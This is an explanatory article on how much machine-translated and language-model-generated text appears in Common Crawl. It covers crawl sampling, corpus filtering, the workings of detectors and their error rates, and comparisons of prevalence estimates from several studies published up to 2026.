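# Machine-translated and AI-generated text in Common Crawl

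## What is Common Crawl, and how is machine-written text in it recognised?

Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that copies part of the public web about once a month and gives the copies away. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 for researchers who lacked the means to crawl the web themselves, and the archive now exceeds 10 petabytes. Each monthly snapshot usually holds more than two billion pages. Developers of large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) take much of their training text from these snapshots. More than 80% of the tokens, or word fragments, used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 came from filtered Common Crawl data. At least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive, according to a count that Common Crawl quotes.

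Some of the text in Common Crawl is machine-written. Site owners had been using software to translate their pages for years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and since then they have also been publishing text from language models. The amount of each is hard to measure because Common Crawl is an uneven sample of the web, with pages of every age, and because detectors make mistakes.

### What the crawler reaches

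Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, finds pages by following links. It prioritises sites with high harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is to the well-linked core of the web. It generally copies only part of a site, and Common Crawl's *Frequently asked questions* describe the dataset as a sample, with a random selection of pages from each site. For the August 2026 snapshot, it collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains between 7 and 20 August (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*), an average of about 65 pages per domain.

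CCBot cannot collect pages behind a login or text inside apps. Site owners can also block it with two lines in robots.txt, the file of instructions for crawlers that most sites keep, and CCBot follows them. Common Crawl removed New York Times articles from recent snapshots over copyright concerns and stopped collecting them, according to *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024). Most of the big social media platforms are also missing.

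Studies of AI text usually narrow the sample further. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, kept only pages from which they could extract at least 500 characters, because detectors are unreliable on short passages. That left 58% of the pages in the snapshots they used. Figures for "the web" in this field therefore describe longish, openly readable pages that the crawler happened to fetch. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) warned that Common Crawl is not a representative sample of the web. Later processing cannot make it one because, as Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, a filter cannot recover a page that nobody fetched. It is hard to say whether these gaps raise or lower the machine-written share. If publishers with paid writers block the crawler more often than others do, the archive would look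 more machine-written than the web is, but the missing social platforms could shift the share in either direction.

### From snapshot to training corpus

A raw snapshot makes poor training material because much of it is menus, adverts and repetition, so developers clean it first. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* describes how the company cleaned 96 snapshots into an open training corpus.

The first step is text extraction, which pulls the article out of the page's code and leaves the navigation and footers behind. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of every page, but Hugging Face found that it kept too much clutter. For one 2019 snapshot, this version had about a quarter more text than a dedicated extraction tool produced, and a model trained on it performed worse.

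The next step is language identification, in which software guesses the language of each page so that developers can keep the pages they want. Google kept only English pages in C4, an older corpus built from a single snapshot of April 2019. Quality filters then remove pages with faults such as heavily repeated lines. Hugging Face had about 36 trillion tokens left after its first round of filtering.

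The last big cut is the removal of duplicates. Hugging Face broke each document into overlapping five-word sequences and compared compact fingerprints of them, aiming to catch documents at least 75% alike. The method catches about 77% of pairs that are 75% alike and almost 99% of pairs that are 85% alike. When Hugging Face removed duplicates across all the snapshots at once, only 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them did hardly better than models trained on data with the duplicates left in. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of the text that remained was worse than the 90% removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords, because a page that appears in no other snapshot is often junk. Hugging Face then removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens, and cut these to 15 trillion with more filters. A page that stays online for years can therefore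 enter the corpus many times.

As Hugging Face describes them, none of these steps checks whether a person wrote the text. They catch bad formatting and repetition, and a fluent page from a language model has neither. Machine translations also pass the duplicate check quite easily, because it matches words, and a German version of an English page shares almost none with the original.

### Crawl date and publication date

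A snapshot's date is the date when CCBot fetched the pages, which may have been written at any time before that. Of the 2.14 billion pages in the August 2026 snapshot, about 0.7 billion were at addresses the crawler had never visited. Those pages may also be old, since the crawler can first find a page from 2009 in 2026.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimated the age of the text in C4 by taking a million random addresses and looking up when the Internet Archive, a separate library of old web pages, had first recorded each one. By that measure, 92% of the text dated from 2011 to 2019, and a noticeable part of the rest was ten to twenty years old when Common Crawl collected it. The estimate is rough because the Internet Archive sometimes records a page months after its creation, and it held only about 65% of C4's addresses.

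Cheng and colleagues studied the same problem by testing language models. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured which month's wording each model predicted best. The RedPajama models predicted the 2019 versions best, even though their training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. This was partly because new Common Crawl snapshots contained old text.

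This matters for machine-written text because its share of all pages can differ from its share of new pages. Suppose that a third of the pages in a snapshot date from after ChatGPT's release, and that language models wrote 30% of those and none of the older ones. Then 10% of all pages are AI-generated. A developer about to train on the snapshot needs that 10% figure, while someone studying what people publish now needs the 30% figure. If the share among new pages stayed at 30%, the share of all pages would keep rising towards it as old pages dropped offline.

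Measuring the share of new pages requires publication dates, which most pages lack. In the samples behind Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, 10% to 15% of pages had a publication date in their code, and those pages were not a random subset. Other researchers instead use the date a site first appeared in an archive.

### Two kinds of machine-written text

Machine translation starts from a text that already exists. The owner of an English article can run it through translation software and publish it in twenty more languages without being able to read any of them. Owners presumably do this because each version can appear in searches in another language and show adverts there, and an extra page costs almost nothing.

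AI-generated text is text that a language model wrote or substantially edited. Unlike a translation, it needs no original. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes commercial website builders that produce an entire blog from its title and a one-sentence summary of each post. The study looked for sites made up mostly of AI-generated text and found a clear financial incentive behind 79.6% of those in Common Crawl, compared with 59.9% of other sites. Many of the AI-generated sites belong to ordinary businesses, such as plumbers and clinics, that want some text around an appointment form. Others seem to exist only to earn money from adverts. One group of 18 sites shared an advertising account and had more than 290,000 posts between them. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, under the name of an invented author. Another group of 32 sites carried no adverts and seems to have existed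 to sell links to sites that wanted to rank higher in search results.

Researchers recognise machine-translated text mainly by finding the same sentence in several languages. A page that a language model wrote from scratch may have no such translations, so researchers use detectors that judge it by its wording.

### How detectors work

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, sort detectors into trained classifiers and methods that look for a statistical signature.

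A classifier learns from labelled examples. Open Pangram, a free detector from the company Pangram, is a small language model trained further on texts labelled as written by people, written by people with AI editing, or written entirely by AI. It scores a new text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and users choose their own cut-off, so two studies can run the same detector and count different texts. Pew Research Center counted any page that scored 0.2 or above. Visokay and colleagues set their cut-off for English at the score where the detector flagged 1% of a test set of human texts.

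Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, needs no labelled examples. It uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token at each point in a text. The negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually follows measures how unexpected that token was. It is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The average over the whole text is the log-perplexity. This tends to be lower for text from language models than for text written by people, because models pick words that other models also rate as likely.

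On its own this test fails rather easily. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result had a high perplexity, because "capybara" and "astrophysicist" seldom meet, and a simple test would have credited it to a human. The oddity came from the request, which a detector never sees. Binoculars corrects for it with a second, closely related model:

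score = log-perplexity of the text ÷ log cross-perplexity of the two models

The cross-perplexity measures how unlikely one model's predictions are, on average, according to the other model on the same text. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so its effect largely cancels out, and the resulting score reflects how much the text differs from what a machine would have written. A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well under the cut-off of 0.901.

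Both approaches fail in some cases. Binoculars mistakes text that models have memorised for machine-written text, and He and Govindan found that this led their system to flag a site hosting the Bible. Newer language models are a more serious problem. In September 2026, He and Govindan's Binoculars-based system missed all 67 sites that they made with the latest version of one website builder. The system detected every one when it used Pangram's commercial classifier, but running Pangram on 100,000 sites would have cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. This difference in cost partly explains why large studies rely on weaker tools.

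### From flagged pages to prevalence

Two numbers describe a detector's mistakes. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags, and sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that it correctly flags. The flagged pages in a sample are a mixture of the two:

share flagged = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Prevalence here is the true share of machine-written pages. Rearranging gives the standard correction, which statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

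prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If a detector flags 12% of pages and has a false-positive rate of 2%, the true share of machine-written pages depends on its sensitivity. The share is 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5%, if the sensitivity is 82%, and 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%, if the sensitivity is 52%.

The direction of the error in the raw share also varies. With the first detector, the raw share is too high when the true share is below 10%, because false alarms outnumber misses, and too low when the true share is above 10%. An uncorrected graph will therefore start too high and rise too slowly. If a detector's sensitivity drops from 82% to 52% because site owners have moved to newer language models, the raw share would stay at 12% even as the true share rises from 12.5% to 20%.

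The estimate therefore depends on the detector's two error rates, and the false-positive rate is much easier to measure. Researchers can run the detector on snapshots from before 2022, where nearly every flag must be a mistake. This check matters because the cut-off that Visokay and colleagues had set for a 1% false-positive rate on test texts flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from those older snapshots. Nobody has a labelled set of the machine-written pages actually on the web with which to measure sensitivity, so researchers take that figure from collections of AI text made for testing, often with models that are a few years old.

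The correction works for totals but doesn't help with a single page or site. In an example from He and Govindan, 5% of sites are machine-written, and a detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of human sites. Out of 1,000 sites, it flags all 50 machine-written ones and 9.5 of the 950 human ones, so about one in six flagged sites is human-written. This is the base-rate problem. When machine-written sites are rare, even a small error rate on human sites can produce a large share of the flags. If 25% of sites were machine-written, the same detector would be wrong about only one in 34 flagged sites. To reduce false alarms, He and Govindan judged each site on 15 pages together, which lowered the share of human sites wrongly flagged to 0.12%. At that rate, about one in 45 flagged sites would be a false alarm in the 5% example.

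## How much of the crawled web is machine-translated?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the whole of Common Crawl. There is good evidence that much of the text in many smaller languages is machine-translated, but hardly any evidence for a specific figure in English. Most of the evidence comes from an Amazon study, *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024). Mehak Dhaliwal, a co-author, told VICE (*A ‘Shocking’ Amount of the Web is Already AI-Translated Trash, Scientists Determine*) that the work was prompted by colleagues who were native speakers of low-resource languages (those with little text online) and had noticed that much of the web in their own language seemed to be machine-translated.

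### Grouping sentences with their translations

The Amazon team looked for sentences that exist in several languages. They started from ccMatrix, a collection of sentence pairs that Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues at Facebook had mined from Common Crawl (*CCMatrix*, 2019). The Facebook researchers removed repeated paragraphs, identified the language of each page and discarded pages whose wording was too unlike Wikipedia's. They then used a program called LASER to turn each remaining sentence into 1,024 numbers, which are similar for sentences with similar meanings in any language. Two sentences in different languages with very similar numbers are probably translations of each other.

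Similarity alone is a poor test, because a stock phrase about cookies or delivery times resembles hundreds of sentences in every other language. Schwenk and colleagues therefore compared each pair with its rivals:

margin score = similarity of the two sentences ÷ average similarity of each to its 16 nearest neighbours in the other language

If two sentences have a similarity of 0.90 and their neighbours average 0.80, the score is about 1.13. This is above the cut-off of 1.06, so the pair stays in. If the neighbours average 0.88, the score is 1.02 and the pair drops out.

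This first version of ccMatrix covered ten snapshots and 38 languages. Thompson and colleagues used the larger version that Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues (2021) published, with 10.8 billion pairs in 90 languages. The pairs came from 71 billion unique sentences in 32 snapshots from December 2017 to February 2020. The newest pages were more than four years old when Thompson and colleagues published in August 2024. ChatGPT cannot have written any of them, but snapshots from before 2022 clearly contain machine-written text too.

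Thompson and colleagues then merged the pairs into groups. If "hello" is paired with the Spanish "hola" and also with the Portuguese "olá", all three belong together. They worked through the pairs from the highest margin score to the lowest. If neither sentence in a pair was in a group yet, the pair started a new one. If one already was, the other joined it. They then kept one sentence per language in each group, because the extras mostly differed in punctuation or capital letters. This left 6.4 billion unique sentences in 2.2 billion groups. A sentence whose group spans three or more languages is called multi-way parallel, and the number of languages in the group is its parallelism.

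At least one translation turned up for 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones. Average parallelism was 4.0 in the ten languages with the most text and 8.6 in the ten with the least, so a translated sentence in a small language typically had versions in seven or eight others. Sentences in large groups also differed from those in small ones:

| Languages in the group | Share of all translated sentences | Estimated translation quality | Length of English sentences (characters) | English sentences on conversation and opinion |
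|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 104 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 60 | 40.1% |

The quality scores come from CometQE, a model trained on human ratings of translations. They fall by 6.2 points from the smallest groups to the largest, and they fall for both short and long sentences. For the last column, professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences into twenty topics.

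Thompson and colleagues then searched the web for a hundred of the conversation-and-opinion sentences from heavily translated groups. The vast majority came from articles that took little knowledge or effort to write, such as six tips for new boat owners or a piece on deciding to be happy. The English showed no signs of translation. They concluded that somebody was producing low-effort articles in English, probably for advertising revenue, and machine-translating them into many languages.

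### What the 57.1% figure measures

The last three rows of the table add up to 57.1% of translated sentences, but the number became famous as a share of the whole web. Digital Trends' *57% of the internet may already be AI sludge* reported it as the share of online content that is AI-generated or AI-translated, and VICE wrote that over half of the sentences on the web had been translated into two or more languages.

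Thompson and colleagues found that 57.1% of sentences with a known translation appeared in three or more languages. They did not count sentences without a known translation, which were the great majority. Before near-duplicates were removed, there were 7.9 billion sentences with translations, about 11% of the 71 billion sentences of filtered text that Schwenk and colleagues started with. On that basis, sentences in three or more languages made up roughly 6% of the filtered text. That 6% includes originals and human translations, and it does not measure text generated by chatbots.

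### Did machines make the translations?

Thompson and colleagues inferred that text was machine-translated from its low quality and its appearance in many languages. This is plausible, since few people would pay translators to put tips for boat owners into a dozen languages, but the measurements are less conclusive.

Thompson and colleagues used CometQE to score only eight translation directions, all between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, because its training data covered them. Their main claim, however, is about much smaller languages. The 6.2-point fall in scores also can't be converted into a share of machine translations, because careless human translators would lower the scores too.

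Errors in the matching might lower them too. A sentence joins a group by matching any one member, so a French and a German sentence can end up together only because each resembles the same English one. Bigger groups leave more room for such loose matches. But pairs in bigger groups had higher margin scores, so they were better matches by LASER's measure.

LASER is biased toward machine translation. Thompson and colleagues compared human translations with the output of five online translation systems, and LASER placed the machine versions closer to the original in all seven translation directions they tried, by 2.8% on average. If the big groups are machine-translated, they should therefore have high margin scores. The same bias probably means that ccMatrix contains too many machine translations relative to human ones.

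Another difficulty is that the groups include originals. If each of the 2.2 billion groups contains one, about a third of the 6.4 billion sentences are not translations. This matters a great deal for English, because many of the articles seem to have been written in English first, so most of the 9.4% could be originals. It matters much less for a small language in a group of ten, because the text was probably not written in that language first.

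However, the share of sentences that had a translation can't be calculated for the smallest languages, because Schwenk and colleagues reported total sentence counts for only 54 of the 90 languages. The crawl may also inflate the share in any language, since the crawler follows links and many pages link to their own translations.

People have translated some texts, most obviously the Bible, into hundreds of languages. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual version of FineWeb, examined data in more than 500 languages and found that many of the small collections were almost entirely Bible or Wikipedia text. Human translation of this kind probably explains little of the pattern in ccMatrix. Religion accounted for 3.4% of English sentences in two-language groups and 5.4% in the largest groups, a small rise compared with that of conversation and opinion. Thompson and colleagues also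 limit their claim to languages that translation software supports, which excludes many of the smallest languages in FineWeb2.

The team behind ParaCrawl, another collection of translated web text, provides the best independent support. They told Thompson and colleagues that when they used a few simple rules to delete the output of common translation plug-ins, they lost most of their text in low-resource languages that popular translation systems support. This evidence does not depend on LASER or on quality scores, because plug-ins leave traces in a page's code or address.

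### An audit of Yiddish

In *MAMELOSHNLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) used similar traces to audit every page labelled as Yiddish in mC4, a 101-language training corpus that Google filtered from Common Crawl and described in 2021. The audit covered 143,708 pages from 7,621 domains.

Katz and colleagues began with web addresses. A site that translates itself automatically tends to give each language a code, so its Yiddish version has an address that begins with "yi." or contains "/yi/". Some real Yiddish publications have similar addresses, including the Yiddish edition of the *Forward*, a Jewish newspaper. To tell the two apart, the researchers looked up how many language editions each site had in Common Crawl. In samples of 50 domains, the suspected translations came from sites with an average of 25 editions, while the sites of native publishers averaged fewer than one recognisable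 edition.

They also read sampled pages and checked several hundred domains by hand. Most of the suspect sites were content farms or were about gambling, gaming or pornography. Such content is an unusually useful sign of machine translation in Yiddish, because most of the language's native speakers today belong to strictly Orthodox Jewish communities, which are very unlikely to publish it.

| Pages labelled Yiddish in mC4 | Share |
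|---|---|
| Known Yiddish sources | 42.2% |
| Machine-translated | 29.8% |
| Hebrew, wrongly labelled | 21.9% |
| Other | 6.2% |

The first two shares are minimums because the "other" pages include some small Yiddish sites and some automatic translations. The Hebrew pages were included because the software that labelled the pages confused Hebrew with Yiddish, which uses the same alphabet.

Vocabulary is a separate check. Yiddish is a Germanic language with many everyday words from Hebrew and Aramaic. These words made up 10.2% of the content words (roughly, words other than very short or common ones) on native pages, but 3.6% on the suspected translations. A translation program can produce understandable Yiddish while replacing many of these words with Germanic ones.

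One language cannot represent all the others, and Yiddish has few speakers who publish online. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes an audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb2, but most languages have had no such audit. The Yiddish figure is still useful because it is a share of all pages labeled Yiddish, a measure the Amazon study could not provide for the smallest languages.

Katz and colleagues then built a cleaner corpus of 915 million words. Digitised books from the Yiddish Book Center supplied 723 million of them, and most of the rest came from two discussion forums. The researchers created MameLoshnLM by continuing to train Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, on this corpus. MameLoshnLM averaged 62.6 across 14 Yiddish tests, compared with 56.8 for the original Llama. On a new test of translation into Yiddish, the score rose from 59.6 to 75.3.

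Its vocabulary changed as well. Words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin made up 6.2% of content words in the reference translations for that test, 4.7% in MameLoshnLM's and 1.6% in Llama's. The word "efsher" ("perhaps") occurred 99 times in the references, 61 times in MameLoshnLM's translations and never in Llama's.

The experiment can't establish that removing machine translations caused these gains, because Katz and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the uncleaned Yiddish pages from mC4. MameLoshnLM was also trained on far more Yiddish than mC4 contains, most of it from books, and the extra text might have produced much of the improvement by itself.

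### Training on translations on purpose

Machine-translated text can be useful training material when its source text is carefully chosen. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) started with about 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational English pages from FineWeb. They translated these sentence by sentence into nine languages with a fairly small translation model, then trained a new 1.3-billion-parameter language model on the English and the translations together.

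Compared with other models, the model did best in the languages with the least natural text. Its average accuracy on tests of understanding and common-sense reasoning was 44.4% in Swahili and 38.7% in Welsh, the highest of all the models compared. Google's Gemma, twice its size, scored 40.2% and 32.3%. Both models averaged 43.8% across the nine languages other than English, though Gemma led in French, 49.8% to 46.1%.

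Many of these tests are adapted from English ones, which may favor a model trained on translated English. On a test of French grammar and vocabulary, the model scored 65.1%, the lowest score among eight models. It also came last, with 48.8%, on an Indonesian test of reasoning about local life that native speakers wrote from scratch.

Wang and colleagues then continued training with a mixture that included about 45 billion tokens of ordinary web text, less than 3% of the total. The French score rose to 74.8% and the Indonesian score to 57.6%. The added Indonesian text came from mC4, so it may well have contained some machine translations too.

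The models were small, and Wang and colleagues do not know whether the benefit would persist in much larger ones. Still, their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that machine translation is inherently bad for training. The translations that Thompson and colleagues describe started as poor articles, and many came from older, weaker software. Wang and colleagues translated good articles with a more recent model. A developer working in Swahili might reasonably discard poor translations found on the web and still pay to have good articles machine-translated.

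### Telling human and machine translation apart

Developers have to find bad translations before they can remove them, and they can't reliably do so from the wording. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) reports tests of whether a detector could distinguish human from machine translations without access to the original text.

They first asked three general-purpose models from 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to identify machine translations. On English translations of European Union legal texts, the models flagged 16% to 23% of the machine translations and 26% to 32% of the human ones, so a flag was slight evidence that a person had translated the text. The models did better on Spanish legal texts, where they caught 57% to 60% of machine translations and wrongly flagged 12% to 16% of human ones. Showing them six labelled examples first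 did not consistently improve the results.

Good machine translations were the hardest to detect. With the six examples, the models flagged about 45% of the lowest-quality translations and about 16% of the highest-quality ones. A detector of this kind will therefore miss more machine-translated text as translation software improves.

Classifiers trained for the task did better, but only on longer passages. Yemanberhan and colleagues trained two on 110,000 labelled sentences and measured balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of human translations and the percentage of machine translations that a classifier labels correctly. Random guessing would score 50%. On single English sentences from medical texts, the two classifiers scored 52% and 51%. On passages of up to 300 tokens, they scored 74% and 86%. The better one caught nearly all the machine translations but, judging by its scores,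 also flagged about a quarter of the human ones.

Translations from unfamiliar software were harder to detect. On English legal passages, one classifier caught 94% of translations from the four systems in its training data and 85% of those from three new systems. For Swahili passages, balanced accuracy ranged from 62% to 84%, and Yemanberhan and colleagues tested only systems that were in the classifiers' training data. The detectors are so far least proven in the low-resource languages where machine translation seems most common. For those languages, counting a site's language editions is a better guide for now, although it would miss sites translated into only one other language.

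## How much of Common Crawl is now written by language models?

Estimates from the summer of 2026 of the share of English pages written by language models range from 10% to 33%. The only study that covers all languages has an estimate of about 24%. The share is generally higher among new pages and sites, and much of the variation comes from differences in what the studies counted. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only articles. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), Dolezal, Alam and colleagues sampled new websites from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine instead of Common Crawl.

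| Study | What it counts | Language | Date | Detector | AI-generated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | All pages | English | July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Dated pages published since ChatGPT's release | English | July 2026 | Open Pangram | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with at least 500 characters of main text | All | August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | 23.6% |
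| Visokay and colleagues | The same | English only | August 2026 | The same | 32.8% |
| He, Govindan and colleagues | New sites with at least 15 pages of prose | English | Early 2026 | Binoculars | 20.9% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, one page each | English | Mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | 35% |
| Graphite | New articles | English | Early 2026 | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | 49.9% |

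### A sample of five million pages

Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from all 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. A simple random sample would have contained few pages from the web's most prominent sites, so they divided the domains in each snapshot into six tiers by PageRank, which is roughly the share of time that somebody clicking links at random would spend on a domain. The top tier holds about 900 domains, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and the lowest holds 90% of all domains. They took every domain in the top tier and a random selection from the others, then drew pages at random from each selected domain.

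The researchers ran Open Pangram on every page and Binoculars on every page with some English. They used the 30 snapshots from before 2022 as a control for false positives. Open Pangram's false-positive rate varied widely with the kind of page. It flagged 4.5% of the pre-2022 pages that were only in English, but 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. Among the English-only pages, it flagged 5.2% on .com domains and 2.2% on .edu domains. Subtracting a single rate from all the results would have distorted the comparisons, so they estimated separate rates for different kinds of page.

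They also checked whether the old flags were mistakes by running Pangram 4, the company's newer commercial detector, on 20,100 of the control pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. The false alarms tended to come from the same sites, so page templates probably caused many of them.

The last step was to reweight the sample to match the whole crawl. A statistical model estimated the AI-generated share for each combination of language, text length, tier and domain type, and the researchers weighted each estimate by the number of such pages in the snapshot. The results by language show how the total comes about:

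| Language of the page, August 2026 | Share of eligible pages | AI-generated share | Contribution to the total (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 35.9% | 32.8% | 11.78 |
| No English | 37.3% | 17.0% | 6.34 |
| English and another language | 25.0% | 20.2% | 5.05 |
| Unknown | 1.7% | 27.8% | 0.47 |

The contributions add up to 23.6%. The total barely changed before early 2023, then grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

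### Which pages are AI-generated

AI-generated text is most common on obscure sites. Its share rises steadily from 11.6% of pages in the top tier to 27.5% in the lowest. The two lowest tiers consist of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, including a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon. They hold 70.5% of eligible pages and account for 78.8% of the growth since December 2021. He, Govindan and colleagues likewise found plumbers and clinics among their AI-generated sites.

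The differences between domain types are larger. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of .com pages are AI-generated, compared with 20.4% on .net, 14.6% on .org, 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. Differences in the mix of languages, lengths and tiers explain only a small part of this variation. When they gave every domain type the same mix, the estimate for .com fell to 26.4% and the estimate for .gov rose to 7.5%.

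In February 2023, the AI-generated share was only 0.6 percentage points higher among English-only pages than among pages without English. By August 2026, the gap was 15.8 points. Long pages (300 words or more) also had about twice the AI-generated share of short ones, 30.2% against 15.2%. The comparison by length is less reliable, because the researchers assumed that the detectors catch AI text equally well at every length, and detectors usually do worse on short texts.

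### How far to trust the 24%

The estimate for non-English pages is the least certain. It depends on a detector sensitivity of 0.363, measured on a single benchmark of text by models from around 2023. The benchmark leaves out French, Spanish and Japanese, and more than half of the non-English pages in the sample are in languages that none of the test sets cover. At that sensitivity, the simple correction counts every extra flagged page as nearly three AI-generated ones, so a small error in the rate changes the estimate a lot. Visokay and colleagues refitted their model with other assumptions and got between 13.3% and 18.4% for these pages. The estimate for English pages stayed well above that for non-English pages each time, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

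The 24% figure depends almost entirely on Open Pangram, because the second detector, Binoculars, adds very little. Binoculars detected between 34% and 73% of AI text in the benchmarks, but it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest snapshots. According to the fitted model, it is barely better than chance on web pages.

With only one useful detector, a rise in AI text is hard to distinguish from a rise in false positives. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the false-positive rate changed only once, after 2021. When they let it drift gradually in a small pilot, their estimates of the AI-written share of the latest snapshots ranged from 9% to 22%. The published range of 22.9% to 24.4% doesn't account for this uncertainty.

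Some evidence points against a large drift. Pew Research Center ran 62,370 of its pages through Pangram 3.3, a commercial detector that flagged almost nothing from before ChatGPT, and found a similar rise. Pangram 3.3 and Open Pangram come from the same company, so they may share some mistakes. Em dashes are a cruder sign of AI-generated text, but counting them doesn't require a detector. In pages published since ChatGPT's release, Pew counted 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 and 11.2 in the first half of 2026.

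The 24% also leaves out older machine translation. If Open Pangram flagged a machine-translated page from 2020, that flag counted toward the false-positive rate, so the correction treats such pages as not AI-generated. People now translate with language models too, and a page translated that way could count as both machine-translated and AI-generated. Adding the two shares would therefore not give the total share of machine-written pages.

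### Why Pew's figure is so much lower

Pew Research Center and Visokay and colleagues both ran the Open Pangram detector on English pages, from snapshots a month apart. Pew put the AI-written share at 10%, and Visokay and colleagues put it at 32.8%. Detector errors explain very little of this gap. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, and it caught 72% of AI text in the main English benchmark. Applying the standard correction for these error rates raises Pew's figure to (10 − 1) / (72 − 1), or about 13%. The model that Visokay and colleagues fitted implies that the detector catches more than 90% of AI text on English pages, which would leave Pew's figure at about 10%.

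The cut-offs may explain some of the difference. Pew Research Center chose its cut-off of 0.2 to match Pangram 3.3, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of pages. Visokay and colleagues' cut-off produced more false alarms on old pages (4.5% against about 1%), so it may have been looser and caught more lightly edited text. But part of that gap comes from their sampling, because they deliberately included many pages from central domains, where false alarms were most common. In the two lowest tiers, the rate was only 2.5% to 2.7%.

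The choice of which pages to include probably matters most. Visokay and colleagues dropped the 42% of pages with little or no main text, while Pew describes no minimum length. If 42% of English pages were dropped and none of them contained AI text, 32.8% of the eligible pages would be about 19% of all English pages. Pew's sample might also include pages that mix English with another language. Counting those pages lowers Visokay and colleagues' estimate from 32.8% to 27.6% of eligible pages, or about 16% of all pages.

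The remaining gap, between 16% and a corrected 13%, could come from differences in text extraction. Pew Research Center gave the detector all the text on each page, which can include menus and footers, whereas Visokay and colleagues first extracted the main text. A human-written menu could pull an AI-generated article's score below the cut-off. If 16% of pages were AI-generated and Open Pangram flagged only 10% of all pages, its sensitivity on Pew's pages would have to be about 57%, which is plausible but a guess.

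University and government pages don't fit this explanation. Pew Research Center flagged about 1.0% of .edu pages in the first half of 2026, up only slightly from 0.6% in early 2021. Visokay and colleagues estimate 6.1%, which would still be about 3.5% after allowing for the pages they dropped. Pew's sample is small, with roughly 16 flagged .edu pages in 2026, but the difference looks too wide to be chance. Visokay and colleagues' own comparison with Pew doesn't explain the difference either. They calculate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages without text extraction and write that this "brackets" Pew's 10%, although 10% is below that range.

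Running both procedures on the same pages would probably settle the matter. Until somebody does, Visokay and colleagues' estimate seems more relevant to training, because developers extract the main text and usually discard very short pages.

### New pages and the whole crawl

Graphite analyzed 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl that were dated between January 2020 and March 2026. It counted an article as AI-generated if a detector attributed most of it to AI, then averaged the results of three commercial detectors. One of them, GPTZero, classifies each article as a whole, and Graphite counted articles it labeled "mixed" as AI-generated. The share of AI-generated articles reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 49.6% in early 2025, and has stayed near 50% since.

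In Graphite's tests, the detectors wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed, on average, fewer than 2% of 6,000 articles that Graphite generated with three recent models. But the generated articles came from simple prompts and were unedited. If more writers now edit AI drafts or use tools that disguise them, missed articles could explain some of the plateau.

Graphite suspects that publishers lost enthusiasm because AI-generated articles do badly in search results. The agency sells advice on growing search traffic, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. A study by He, Govindan and colleagues found little sign of such a penalty in Bing, where AI-generated sites had a median rank of 12 and other sites 11. Google may rank them differently.

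Dolezal and colleagues found that 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They took one page from each site and kept its longest paragraph if it had at least 100 words. He, Govindan and colleagues were stricter and counted a site only if most of its prose looked machine-written. Only 9% of the sites they sampled had the 15 pages of English prose their method needs. Of those, 7.3% were mostly AI-generated. The share was 2.0% for sites that first appeared in late 2022, 25.0% for early 2025 and 20.9% for early 2026.

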